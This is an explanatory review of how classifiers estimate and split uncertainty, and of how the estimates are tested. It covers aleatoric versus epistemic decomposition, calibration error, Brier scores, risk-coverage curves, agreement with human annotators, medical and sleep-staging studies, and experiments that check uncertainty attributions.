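Even a perfect formula would have to use the ensemble's predictions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that these predictions leave out part of the epistemic uncertainty. Their argument uses regression, where the arithmetic is simplest.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital and learns a variance from its own squared errors. Patients in one group stay 10 days on average, with a variance of 4, but the model predicts 7 days. Its squared errors average 4 + 3² = 13, so it learns a variance of 13, which becomes the aleatoric estimate. A better model would remove 9 of the 13. If every member of an ensemble makes the same error, their predictions agree and the epistemic estimate is close to zero. A systematic error, or bias, therefore inflates the aleatoric estimate without appearing in the epistemic one.

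Even with flexible neural networks, lack of knowledge can be mistaken for noise. Engineers use regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage complicated functions, to stop a network from memorising its training data. But regularised networks can all smooth over the same real detail. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble missed some of the oscillations, and in that region it reported too much aleatoric uncertainty and little epistemic uncertainty, roughly the reverse of the truth.

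Suppose a subtle pattern in a scan perfectly separates patients with cancer from those without it, but no member of the ensemble has learned it. Each member may then predict 50%. The entropy formula would give an aleatoric part of 0.693 and an epistemic part of zero, although a better model could remove all the uncertainty.

Their second argument concerns variance. A prediction $\hat y$ depends on the training data $D$ and on the random seed $\gamma$, and its variance has a term for each:

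$$Var(\hat y) = E_D[Var_\gamma(\hat y)] + Var_D(E_\gamma[\hat y])$$

The first term is how much predictions vary between seeds when the training data stays the same. The second is how much the average over seeds would change if the hospital had treated a different sample of patients. The members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so comparing their predictions measures only the first term.

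To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets from the same curve and trained ten networks on each. The variance across these networks was larger than the epistemic estimate from a single deep ensemble. Training each ensemble member on a resampled copy of the data captures some of the second term, but the resulting estimates were also too low, as were those from the other methods they tried. They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty.

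### Testing each part against its own cause

De Jong and colleagues reject the correlation between the two estimates as a test of whether they have been separated, because if ambiguous photographs are also rare, accurate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty will be correlated. They instead propose that each estimate should change with its own kind of uncertainty (consistency) and not with the other kind (orthogonality). Consistency alone isn't enough, because total uncertainty rises with both kinds and would meet this requirement as an estimate of either.

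Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so the test changes them one at a time. In one experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change epistemic uncertainty only. In the other, they scrambled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples, which should change aleatoric uncertainty only. The fall in accuracy shows how strong each change was. If $u_a$ and $u_e$ are the two estimates, and $U_a$ and $U_e$ are the falls in accuracy caused by label noise and by lack of data, the uncertainty disentanglement error is

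$$UDE = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1|+|\rho(u_e,U_e)-1|+|\rho(u_a,U_e)|+|\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is a correlation. A perfect split scores 0. Reporting the total uncertainty twice would score about 0.5, since it would pass the first two requirements and fail the others, so 0.5 is a useful reference point.

Across two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings, the entropy formula had an average error of 0.36 to 0.46, depending on how the ensemble was made, which is only slightly better than no separation. Another method, in which the network outputs a variance for each logit, had an average error of 0.51 to 0.73.

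The result for a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet was more informative. Its overall error was 0.248, and nearly all of that came from one failure:

| Estimate | Correlation with its own cause | Correlation with the other cause (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.999 | 0.947 |
| Epistemic | 0.974 | 0.015 |

The epistemic estimate changed with the amount of data but not with the label noise, while the aleatoric estimate changed with both. This is a substantive response to the benchmark because it traces the fault to the aleatoric estimate.

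The reply has limits. If the bias argument is right, the aleatoric estimate should fall as the training set grows and shared mistakes disappear. On CIFAR-10 it usually rose, possibly because networks trained on few images memorised them and became overconfident. When the researchers started from networks already trained on ImageNet, as many engineers do, the aleatoric estimate did fall with more data. But each estimate then correlated above 0.9 with the wrong cause, and the overall error was 0.545. Toure and Stephens independently found that reusing a trained network makes the separation worse. The favourable ImageNet result may therefore not carry over to a hospital that adapts an existing network to its own scans.

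The test is also slightly unfair to a perfect estimator, because noise makes a risk harder to learn. With 100 records, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for a risk of 5% and 5 points for a risk of 50%. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore rise somewhat when labels get noisier, yet this counts as an error in the test. More importantly, all the correlations use averages over a whole dataset, so a good score doesn't guarantee a correct split for any individual case, as De Jong and colleagues acknowledge.

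### Learning the two parts from separate targets

Another response is to stop deriving both parts from the same predictions. Two models from 2026 do this with a concept bottleneck, in which the classifier first predicts attributes that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then bases its decision on those attributes.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, which places five small prediction heads on top of a language model. Each head predicts a probability for each attribute, and CREDENCE reports the range from the lowest to the highest, called a credal set. The variance between heads is the epistemic score. A separate output, trained to predict how much human annotators disagreed, gives the aleatoric score.

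On restaurant reviews, where annotators had marked about half the attribute labels "unknown", CREDENCE's aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.785 with the rate of "unknown" labels, compared with 0.356 for the best conventional method. But when the researchers trained CREDENCE without the annotators' disagreement, the correlation fell to between 0.356 and 0.523, so much of the gain came from training on that disagreement. The epistemic score's correlation with the model's errors was 0.287, compared with 0.189 for a conventional ensemble with the same number of heads. On a dataset with 28 emotions, the aleatoric and epistemic correlations were only 0.198 and 0.071.

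Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, separate the parts more strictly. One output learns to predict the size of the model's own error on each attribute, and this is the epistemic score. Another learns the entropy of the annotators' labels. If three of five annotators choose "positive" and two choose "unknown", for example, its target is 0.67. The outputs share no trainable weights, and neither output's training signal can alter the other. Results on five text datasets were:

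| Correlation | Deep ensemble | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two scores | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Epistemic score with errors | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| Aleatoric score with ambiguity | 0.21 to 0.41 | 0.42 to 0.74 |

The near-zero correlation between the scores is the most striking row but the least informative, because the training penalized correlation. Without that penalty, the correlation on the restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23. If the two kinds of uncertainty occur together in the data, as de Jong and colleagues argue they often do, a correlation near zero would be a mistake. The other rows are better evidence. They show that the aleatoric score improved a good deal and the epistemic score only a little.

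The target for the epistemic score is also questionable, because errors include noise. Suppose patients in a group have a true cancer risk of 30% and a perfect model predicts exactly that. Its error is 0.7 for the patients who have cancer and 0.3 for those who don't, an average of 0.42. The model has nothing left to learn about these patients, but it would be trained to report substantial epistemic uncertainty.

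Both papers use the scores to sort cases into four groups. For a set of 500 questions, the strictly separated model gave these results:

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Proposed action | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Trust the answer | 119 | 76% |
| High | Low | Collect more data | 136 | 66% |
| Low | High | Ask a person to review | 127 | 83% |
| High | High | Don't answer | 118 | 60% |

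A conventional method put 79% of the questions into the first and last groups, leaving few for the other two. The model was more accurate on the questions it would send for review than on those it would trust. CREDENCE showed the same pattern on restaurant reviews, with 86% accuracy on those it would send for review and 79% on those it would trust. Human review may still be worthwhile for finding questions on which reasonable people differ, but it would be a poor use of people's time for catching mistakes.

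These models also need unusual training data, with labels for the intermediate attributes and either several annotators per item or some other record of how much the answers vary. A hospital would have to pay several specialists to read every training scan, although it wouldn't need them for new patients. The aleatoric score then predicts disagreement among those specialists, so it will be low if they all overlook the same sign of disease.

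### What a user can infer from a split score

A large epistemic part means that equally reasonable versions of the model give different predictions for the patient. This is a good reason for caution and some reason to expect that more data would help. A small epistemic part is much weaker evidence that the model has learned enough, because the versions compared may all make the same mistake, or there may be too few of them to show how much the predictions can vary.

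Overlapping classes, wrong labels and a pattern that every ensemble member overlooks can all produce a large aleatoric score, so a large score doesn't prove that the uncertainty is irreducible. A hospital can investigate by trying remedies on a small scale. It can train the classifier on half the records and then on all of them, and check whether the additional records reduce errors on similar patients. It can also try a more flexible model, repeat some of the tests, or have specialists recheck some of the labels. Passing the case to a doctor may also help because, as de Jong and colleagues note, people often have information about a case that the classifier lacks.

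Comparing scores can also mislead, because the epistemic share can rise simply when an engineer adds members to the ensemble, and it can differ between two patients because one has a lower predicted risk. Comparing patients with similar predicted risks, using the same ensemble, avoids both problems. If the hospital only has to decide which patients to refer to a doctor, it can use the total uncertainty without dividing it.

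## Checking the estimated amount against errors and human disagreement

Referring patients by total uncertainty makes sense only if the classifier is wrong more often when its uncertainty is high. Researchers test this on large groups of decisions because a single diagnosis can't show whether an uncertainty estimate was right. If a classifier is 90% confident that a woman is healthy and she turns out to have cancer, its confidence may have been too high, or the 90% may have been right and she may be one of the 10 in 100 patients for whom such a decision is wrong.

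### Calibration error

The most common test uses the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Among decisions with a confidence of 90%, about 90% should be correct. Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier departs from this. It sorts $n$ decisions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between the share of correct decisions and the average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of decisions, $n_b$:

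$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share correct}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 200 decisions:

| Confidence | Decisions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 0.05 |

Each bin holds half the decisions, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. The classifier is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other.

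The result depends on how the decisions are binned. If all 200 decisions went into one bin, the average confidence would be 75% and the share correct 72.5%, so the error would be only 0.025. Small bins can instead inflate the error. With ten decisions at 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap of about 0.07 by chance. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) count the need for bins and the sensitivity to small test sets as major limitations of the measure.

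A well-calibrated 90% is also an average over the bin, so it is little guide to the accuracy for any one patient. Half the decisions in the bin might be certain to be correct and the other half correct only 80% of the time. The same averaging can hide differences between social groups.

Calibration tests can help expose deliberate manipulation. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) shows that someone can tamper with a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people a service while the model's accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could make its model falsely unsure about certain applicants and then turn them away. A calibration test on those applicants would show that the model was right much more often than its confidence implied.

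### Proper scoring rules

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't show which decisions are more likely to be wrong. If the classifier in the example reported a confidence of 72.5% for all 200 decisions, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help a doctor choose which decisions to check.

A proper scoring rule penalises both faults. One such rule, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. If the true probability is $p$ and the classifier states $q$, the expected score is

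$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Lower is better, and the lowest value comes from stating the true probability, which is what makes the rule "proper". Here are the scores for three ways of reporting confidence in the same 200 decisions:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.075 | 0.200 |
| 72.5% for every decision | 0 | 0.199 |
| 80% or 65% | 0 | 0.194 |

The original classifier separates the cases, but its probabilities are inaccurate. As a result, its Brier score is almost the same as that of the uninformative classifier, whose probabilities are right on average but don't separate the cases at all. The version that separates the cases and also gives accurate probabilities has the best score.

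The term $p(1-p)$ is noise that no classifier can remove, so even an ideal classifier will score worse at a hospital with harder cases. A Brier score of 0.2 therefore means little on its own, but Brier scores are useful for comparing classifiers on the same patients.

### Risk-coverage curves

Entropy can rank decisions by certainty, but it can't be checked for calibration directly because it isn't a probability of error. A risk-coverage curve tests the ranking by showing the error rate among the most certain 20% of decisions, the most certain 40%, and so on up to all of them. In the example, the error rate is 20% if the classifier decides only the 100 cases with 90% confidence and 27.5% if it decides all cases. If it gave every case the same confidence, the error rate would be about 27.5% whatever share of cases it decided.

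Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, report the accuracy of several existing methods on CIFAR-10, the collection of photographs in ten classes, as a comparison for a method of their own. The corresponding error rates are:

| Method | Top 20% | Top 40% | Top 60% | Top 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.85% | 1.92% | 2.05% | 2.12% | 11.00% |
| Density-aware | 0.05% | 0.17% | 0.67% | 3.36% | 13.39% |
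| LogitNorm | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.62% | 1.47% | 5.64% |

Dropout barely distinguished between the 80% of decisions it ranked most certain, but nearly half of the remaining 20% were wrong. The density-aware method made more errors than dropout overall, but far fewer in the 60% of decisions it ranked most certain. Which method is better depends on how many cases people have time to review.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, but this number improves both when a method is more accurate and when it ranks its decisions better. LogitNorm, which limits the size of a network's raw scores during training, benefits from both. To isolate the ranking, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) rescales the area so that the best possible order scores 0 and a random order scores 1.

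Improving calibration usually does little to improve the ranking of cases by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain why in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Engineers often correct an overconfident network by temperature scaling, which divides all its raw scores by one constant. With two classes, this changes every confidence but never the order of the cases, so the same patients get referred. With more classes, the order can change slightly. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, temperature scaling reduced calibration error considerably but left the risk-coverage curve almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved both, because averaging their predictions can move a case up or down the ranking.

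A good curve means that decisions with high uncertainty are wrong more often, but a particular low-uncertainty decision can still be wrong. For example, an error rate of 0.05% among the least uncertain 20% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs is one mistake in 2,000.

### Reviewing uncertain sleep scores

A risk-coverage curve describes only the decisions left to the classifier, and the outcome of the rest depends on the people who review them. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, studied this in sleep medicine, where technicians divide a night's recording into 30-second epochs and assign each to one of five stages: waking, REM sleep, and three stages of non-REM sleep, from N1 (the lightest) to N3 (the deepest).

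The team trained a classifier on recordings from 20 people and tested it on 20 others, half of whom had sleep apnoea. The classifier used a single channel of brain activity. The team flagged every epoch with an entropy above 1 bit, the entropy of two equally likely stages. A technician then rescored the flagged epochs using all the sensors, without seeing the classifier's answers. The team compared the results with a full manual scoring of each night.

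The classifier classified about two-thirds of the 17,426 epochs correctly. Its entropy tended to be higher when it made errors, averaging 1.07 bits when it was wrong and 0.63 bits when it was right. For N1, however, average entropy was higher when the classifier was right (1.32 bits) than when it was wrong (1.11 bits).

The team measured agreement with the full manual scoring by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The averages over the 20 people in the published results are:

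| Treatment of flagged epochs | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Keep the classifier's answers | 0.55 |
| Use the technician's answers | 0.54 |
| Use the technician's answers only where the doubt is clinically relevant | 0.64 |
| Copy the answers from the full manual scoring | 0.83 |

The average improvement of 0.28 reported in the abstract comes from copying the correct answers, not from the technician's review. The review raised kappa for eleven patients and lowered it for seven, in one case from 0.55 to 0.15, although perfect corrections would have raised that patient's kappa to 0.95. Kang and colleagues restricted the review to clinically relevant doubts, such as whether a stage was REM or N3, only after a broader review had given disappointing results, so the 0.64 needs to be confirmed on new patients.

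Even the 0.83 may make the entropy score look better than it is. The classifier flagged 40% of epochs on average, and correcting a random 40% would also have removed about 40% of the errors. The study doesn't compare the score with random selection. The share of the night flagged for review ranged from 18% for one person to 81% for another, and tended to be higher for people with worse apnoea.

The technician's answers may have differed from the full scoring partly because sleep stages are hard to define. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, human scorers agreed with a kappa of 0.71 overall but only 0.41 for N1. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* reports that, in one dataset, twelve experts all agreed on an average of just 32% of epochs. Some of the classifier's and the technician's apparent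 errors may be answers many experts would accept.

### Human disagreement as a yardstick

If experts disagree about an epoch, a classifier arguably should be uncertain about it. Some datasets record how several people labelled each item, so researchers can compare the entropy of the votes with that of the classifier's prediction. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs. FER+ has up to ten judgements of the emotion on each face.

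Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight networks for each dataset. The rank correlation between a single network's entropy and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy of all eight networks raised the correlation only to 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+.

They also found that all eight networks gave the same answer for 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H photographs even though people disagreed about them. They regard these as critical failures, which seems too harsh because a single dissenter among 51 labellers counts as disagreement. If each labeller made a mistake 1% of the time, 40% of clear photographs would have at least one dissenting label. The networks were wrong about only 8 of the 5,044 photographs counted as failures. The equivalent figure for FER+ is 33.5% of faces, which is more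 worrying because most of the networks were wrong about 103 of those 1,195 faces, or 9%.

The networks had little chance to learn where people disagree, because each training image came with a single label. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) instead trained networks on the full distribution of votes. They recruited 480 people to judge images of handwritten digits, with an average of six people per image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit. Late in training, the correlation between a network's confidence and the share of people who were unsure was −0.62 to −0.71 with the full distributions and −0.34 to −0.47 with majority labels. On test images that had divided the annotators, training on distributions also reduced the divergence between the best of the three networks and the human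 votes from 1.66 to 0.67. The networks were small and the images simple, and the approach may work less well on medical scans.

On ambiguous items, a classifier that ignores annotators' disagreement can have a lower calibration error than one that matches it. Suppose that 60% of annotators call each of a hundred faces sad and 40% call it neutral. If the majority vote is treated as the correct label, "sad" is correct for every face. A classifier that reports 60% sad, matching the annotators exactly, would then have a calibration error of 0.4, while one that reports 100% sad would have an error of zero. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore compare the whole predicted distribution with the whole distribution of votes.

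But people can disagree for reasons other than noise in the data. They may interpret the instructions differently, lack the relevant knowledge or press the wrong key. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) cites work in which annotators' demographics influenced how polite they considered a text to be. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* lists biological causes, badly placed electrodes and the scorers' own mental templates among the reasons for disagreement about sleep stages. Experts can also agree and be wrong, for example if they all overlook the same sign of disease. A classifier that closely agrees with annotators can therefore predict how people would label a case, but that label may not be true of the patient.

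### Scoring the excess error

Researchers can also use repeated labels to estimate how far a classifier's prediction for an item is from the best possible one. If 70% of annotators choose a label, Paplhám and colleagues treat 70% as its true probability. A classifier that gives the label a probability of 90% then has an expected Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.21 is noise and 0.04 is excess error that a better classifier could avoid. With only one label per item, the two can't be separated, because a single vote isn't enough to estimate the 70%.

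Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores picked out items with a large excess error, and compared this ranking with those from other tests. Their main results use log loss instead of the Brier score. Log loss is another proper scoring rule, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the one from risk-coverage curves, but at most 0.18 with the one for detecting photographs from other datasets, and 0.18 with the one for choosing which new examples to label. With the Brier score or the plain error rate, the correlation for detection rose to between 0.22 and 0.53, but the correlation for labelling was still low, at 0.24 and 0.05 respectively. A method that is good at spotting unfamiliar inputs may therefore be poor at spotting decisions that a better classifier would improve.

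The correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings is high partly because about 69% of the expected error on CIFAR-10H was avoidable. In a dataset of tree photographs, training on the full distribution of votes reduced the avoidable share to 23%, and the correlation fell to 0.25. When most of the remaining error is noise, the decisions most likely to be wrong are no longer the ones a better model would fix.

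### Medical images and new hospitals

*Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 studies, selected from 320 candidates published between January 2016 and October 2021. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were the most common methods. The review lists nine studies that measured how performance changed as they discarded uncertain cases, and six that measured calibration. In one study of diabetic eye disease, discarding the most uncertain 20% of images notably improved accuracy on the rest. In another study of the same disease, a Gaussian process gave about the same uncertainty for correct and incorrect positive diagnoses.

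Many results were hard to compare because the studies used different metrics, even when two studies had the same lead researcher. Kurz and colleagues conclude that all 22 studies took place in "very artificial settings" and call for studies of doctors and classifiers working together. Discarding a difficult image improves a classifier's measured performance, but a hospital still has to diagnose that patient, and the sleep study shows that review doesn't always help.

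Later work has at least made the data more realistic. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks. Four were medical: assessing breast density, finding disease on chest X-rays, grading diabetic eye disease and detecting cancer in tissue samples. The test images came from different scanners, populations or laboratories, so the models faced a real distribution shift. The main findings were:

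- Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data.
- Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks. Under shift, it worked best to recalibrate each member before averaging.
- Single networks coped better with shift if the data used to recalibrate them included some unrelated photographs of textures. For ensembles, this often made calibration worse.
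- Better calibration under shift often came at the cost of worse calibration on familiar data.

Other comparisons also favor ensembles. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a large 2019 study in which recalibration after training fell short under shift, while ensembles stayed calibrated. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compares deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that uses fewer computing resources by sharing most weights among its members, on tabular data. The differences between methods grew under shift, and the two ensembles generally did best. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) says that researchers now generally consider dropout less well calibrated than ensembles or Laplace methods, which estimate the uncertainty in a trained network's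 weights.

Even the better methods may not refer the right patients after the data shift. When Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer classifier on tissue samples from a different hospital, its risk-coverage curve moved further from the ideal, so abstaining on uncertain cases removed errors less effectively. With artificially corrupted photographs, the curve moved further from the ideal as the corruption got worse.

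A hospital also cannot judge how unfamiliar its patients are to the classifier from the raw size of an epistemic score. Under distribution shift in the BatchEnsemble comparison, the deep ensemble gave the highest epistemic uncertainty on one dataset, BatchEnsemble on another and dropout on the third. A threshold chosen for one method or hospital may therefore lead to far too many referrals, or too few, when used with another method or at another hospital. The hospital would need to check the threshold against confirmed diagnoses of its own patients, and check it again when it changes its scanner.

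## Experiments that test whether the named sources are right

A hospital can check a referral threshold against confirmed diagnoses, but no record shows which feature made a classifier uncertain about a patient. Researchers who want to test an uncertainty attribution therefore have to design tests whose correct result they know in advance. Some add noise to one feature and check whether it gets a high score. Others remove the features with the highest scores and check whether the uncertainty falls.

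### Planting noise in a known feature

Iversen and colleagues generated 41,500 artificial records with 75 features. Seventy features determined the average outcome, and the other five determined only how widely outcomes scattered around that average. A correct explanation of the uncertainty should give high scores to those five and low scores to the rest. The team measured what proportion of the five appeared among the five top-ranked features, and what share of the total score the five received. A random ranking would put 5/75 of them, or about 0.07, in the top five on average, and equal scores would give them the same share of the total.

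They tested their own method, which adds a variance output to a network and explains it with a standard tool, against CLUE and a version of the entropy-based Shapley method. One of the standard tools was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets. The table shows results for scores averaged over 200 test records:

| Method | Found, most uncertain records | Found, random records | Found, least uncertain records | Share of score, most uncertain records |
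|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output, SHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Variance output, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Entropy-based Shapley values | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| CLUE | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

For the most uncertain records, CLUE ranked most of the five right features at the top, but its scores were so even that the five together got hardly more than their proportional share of the total. CLUE failed on the other records partly because it searches for a change that would make the model more certain, and there is little to find when the model is already fairly certain.

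Averaging over 200 records also hides mistakes about individual ones. When the researchers ranked the features separately for each record, the SHAP version found 70% of the planted features on average, the entropy-based Shapley method 49%, integrated gradients 38% and CLUE 7%. These figures are more relevant than the averaged results to a doctor looking at one patient.

The team then added five noise features to real datasets. One dataset described red wines by 11 measurements, so a random ranking of the resulting 16 features would find 31% of the planted ones. The SHAP version found 85%, the entropy-based Shapley method 41% and CLUE 38%. In a second version, the noise followed a more complicated formula, but the training set held 50 copies of each wine, each with fresh noise. The three methods then found 90%, 72% and 65%. They did better on this harder problem probably because the models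 had more data to learn the noise from. If a model hasn't learned where the noise is, even an attribution that describes the model perfectly will miss the planted features. A failed test therefore doesn't show whether the model or the attribution method is at fault.

In a test with images, Iversen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, one white and one grey. The white digit set the average of a random number and the grey digit set its standard deviation, so all the uncertainty came from the grey one. They then explained the same kind of network with different tools. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave 94% of the score to the grey digit and 3% to the white one. Integrated gradients had done well on the artificial records, but here it gave 38% to the grey digit and 62% to the white one, which shows that a tool that works on tables can fail on images.

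All these tasks were regression, and the planted features affected the scatter but not the average, whereas Iversen and colleagues expect real features often to affect both. The planted features were also recorded without error, so they resemble a column in hospital data that gives the scanner's age more than they resemble a blurred scan. The experiments show that some methods can find a feature that predicts noise, but not that they can find a faulty measurement.

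Watson and colleagues trained classifiers made of 50 decision trees on four public datasets, including one on breast cancer and one on diabetes. For each dataset, they picked a feature at random, corrupted it in the test records with a small amount of Gaussian noise, and compared the Shapley values for entropy before and after. The corrupted features stood out in this comparison, even though the noisy feature values rarely fell outside the range of the training data.

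Some corrupted features had strongly negative scores, because noise can turn a borderline value into a clear one. Someone looking only for features that raise the uncertainty would miss this corruption. The evidence is plots for one feature per dataset, without an error rate or a competing method. A hospital would also need records from before the fault to make the same comparison.

Watson and colleagues ran another test with a numerical outcome and ten features, five that determined the variance and five that determined the average. The features that affected only the average had variance scores close to zero, as they should. The team then deleted a growing share of the data at random. With half the entries missing, a feature that affected the variance still ranked above one that didn't 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

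These tests can show that a method finds a strong source of uncertainty that the researchers fully understand. They are weaker evidence that it will work for a real patient, where the classifier's uncertainty may have several overlapping sources. But there is little reason to use a method on patients if it fails even these simpler tests.

### Planting a gap in the training data

Noise creates aleatoric uncertainty. To create epistemic uncertainty, Bley and colleagues deleted every photograph showing eyeglasses from a training set of celebrity photographs. They trained an ensemble of five networks on the remaining photographs to classify each celebrity as male or female, then trained a copy of the ensemble further on the deleted photographs. They did the same with hats.

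The extra training raised accuracy slightly, from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats. From the test photographs that showed the missing feature, Bley and colleagues then selected the 100 whose uncertainty had fallen most. Before the extra training, the diagonal covariance scores identified the eyeglasses or hat as a main source of uncertainty. Afterwards, these regions contributed much less to it.

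This experiment is closer than the others to how a hospital would use an attribution. The scores pointed to a gap in the data, the researchers filled it, and the uncertainty fell. Because the researchers chose photographs whose uncertainty fell, the finding is that the scores were concentrated on the eyeglasses and hats, which the selection did not guarantee. Without results for the remaining photographs, or for another attribution method, it is hard to say how often the scores would identify a gap that nobody already knew about.

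### Removing the highest-scoring features

A removal test needs no planted source, so researchers can run it on ordinary data. Perez and colleagues blurred the pixels of an image in order of their contribution to the entropy, starting with the highest. After each step they calculated the proportion of the original entropy that had disappeared, and kept the best result so far:

$$URC_i = \text{average over images of } \max_{r\le i}\left[1-\frac{H(x^r)}{H(x)}\right]$$

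Here $x^r$ is the image with its $r$ highest-scoring pixels blurred. The table gives the results at the 5% point, which refers to 5% of the image's information content, approximated by the size of the compressed file, rather than 5% of its pixels. The first three columns are for photographs of faces:

| Method | Smiles | Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes | Clothing | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
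| Autoencoder path (Perez and colleagues) | 0.318 | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.386 | 0.866 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual baseline | 0.176 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.431 | 0.872 |
| Plain integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.117 | 0.196 | 0.508 |
| CLUE | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.076 | 0.289 |

For smiles, the full method removed about four times as much uncertainty as plain integrated gradients and eleven times as much as CLUE. In the other tests, most of the improvement came from using a confident counterfactual image as the baseline. Integrated gradients with a straight path from that image did slightly better than the full method on digits and clothing, and nearly as well on eyebrows and bags under the eyes. The autoencoder's path made a large difference only for smiles, and even there more than two-thirds of the uncertainty remained.

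The formula also produces generous scores, because a later rise in entropy doesn't lower them. An image whose entropy falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and then climbs to 0.69 still scores 25%.

With two classes, a removal test on the most uncertain cases mainly identifies features with a strong influence on the prediction. If a classifier puts a patient's cancer risk at 50%, the entropy is at its maximum, so any replacement that changes the prediction will lower it. With a healthy blood result in place of hers, the risk might fall to 23% and the entropy from 0.693 to 0.541. With a bad result, the risk might rise to 88% and the entropy would fall to 0.365. The test would count both as successes, though they point to opposite diagnoses and neither shows that her blood test was the source of the doubt.

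Bley and colleagues avoided this particular problem by using the variance of an ensemble's predictions on seven regression datasets. They removed features from the highest score to the lowest and measured the area under the curve of remaining uncertainty, so a lower number is better. The averages over the seven datasets were:

| Method | Ensemble of ten networks | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
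| Covariance of relevance scores, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Relevance propagation applied directly to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

Sensitivity analysis did worst, which is unsurprising because it measures only slopes. The covariance method had the best average with both kinds of ensemble, but its lead over ordinary relevance propagation was small. Sampled Shapley values beat the covariance method on one dataset with the ensemble of separately trained networks.

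The comparison doesn't include replacing features in a random order, which would show how much of the fall is due to the scores. This matters because the researchers used the 100 most uncertain test records for each dataset. Such records tend to be unusual, so replacing almost any of their features with typical values could make the models agree more. The differences between methods are still informative, but they apply to disagreement between numeric predictions, and the same ranking may not hold for a classifier's entropy.

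Iversen and colleagues used a different kind of removal test, adding random noise to the three features with the highest average scores and checking whether the model's variance became a worse guide to its errors. On an aircraft-control dataset, the correlation between variance and error fell by 0.17 when SHAP chose the features and by 0.03 when CLUE chose them. On a red wine dataset, it hardly changed for any method. Because this test measures errors as well as uncertainty, a feature can't do well on it merely by changing the prediction.

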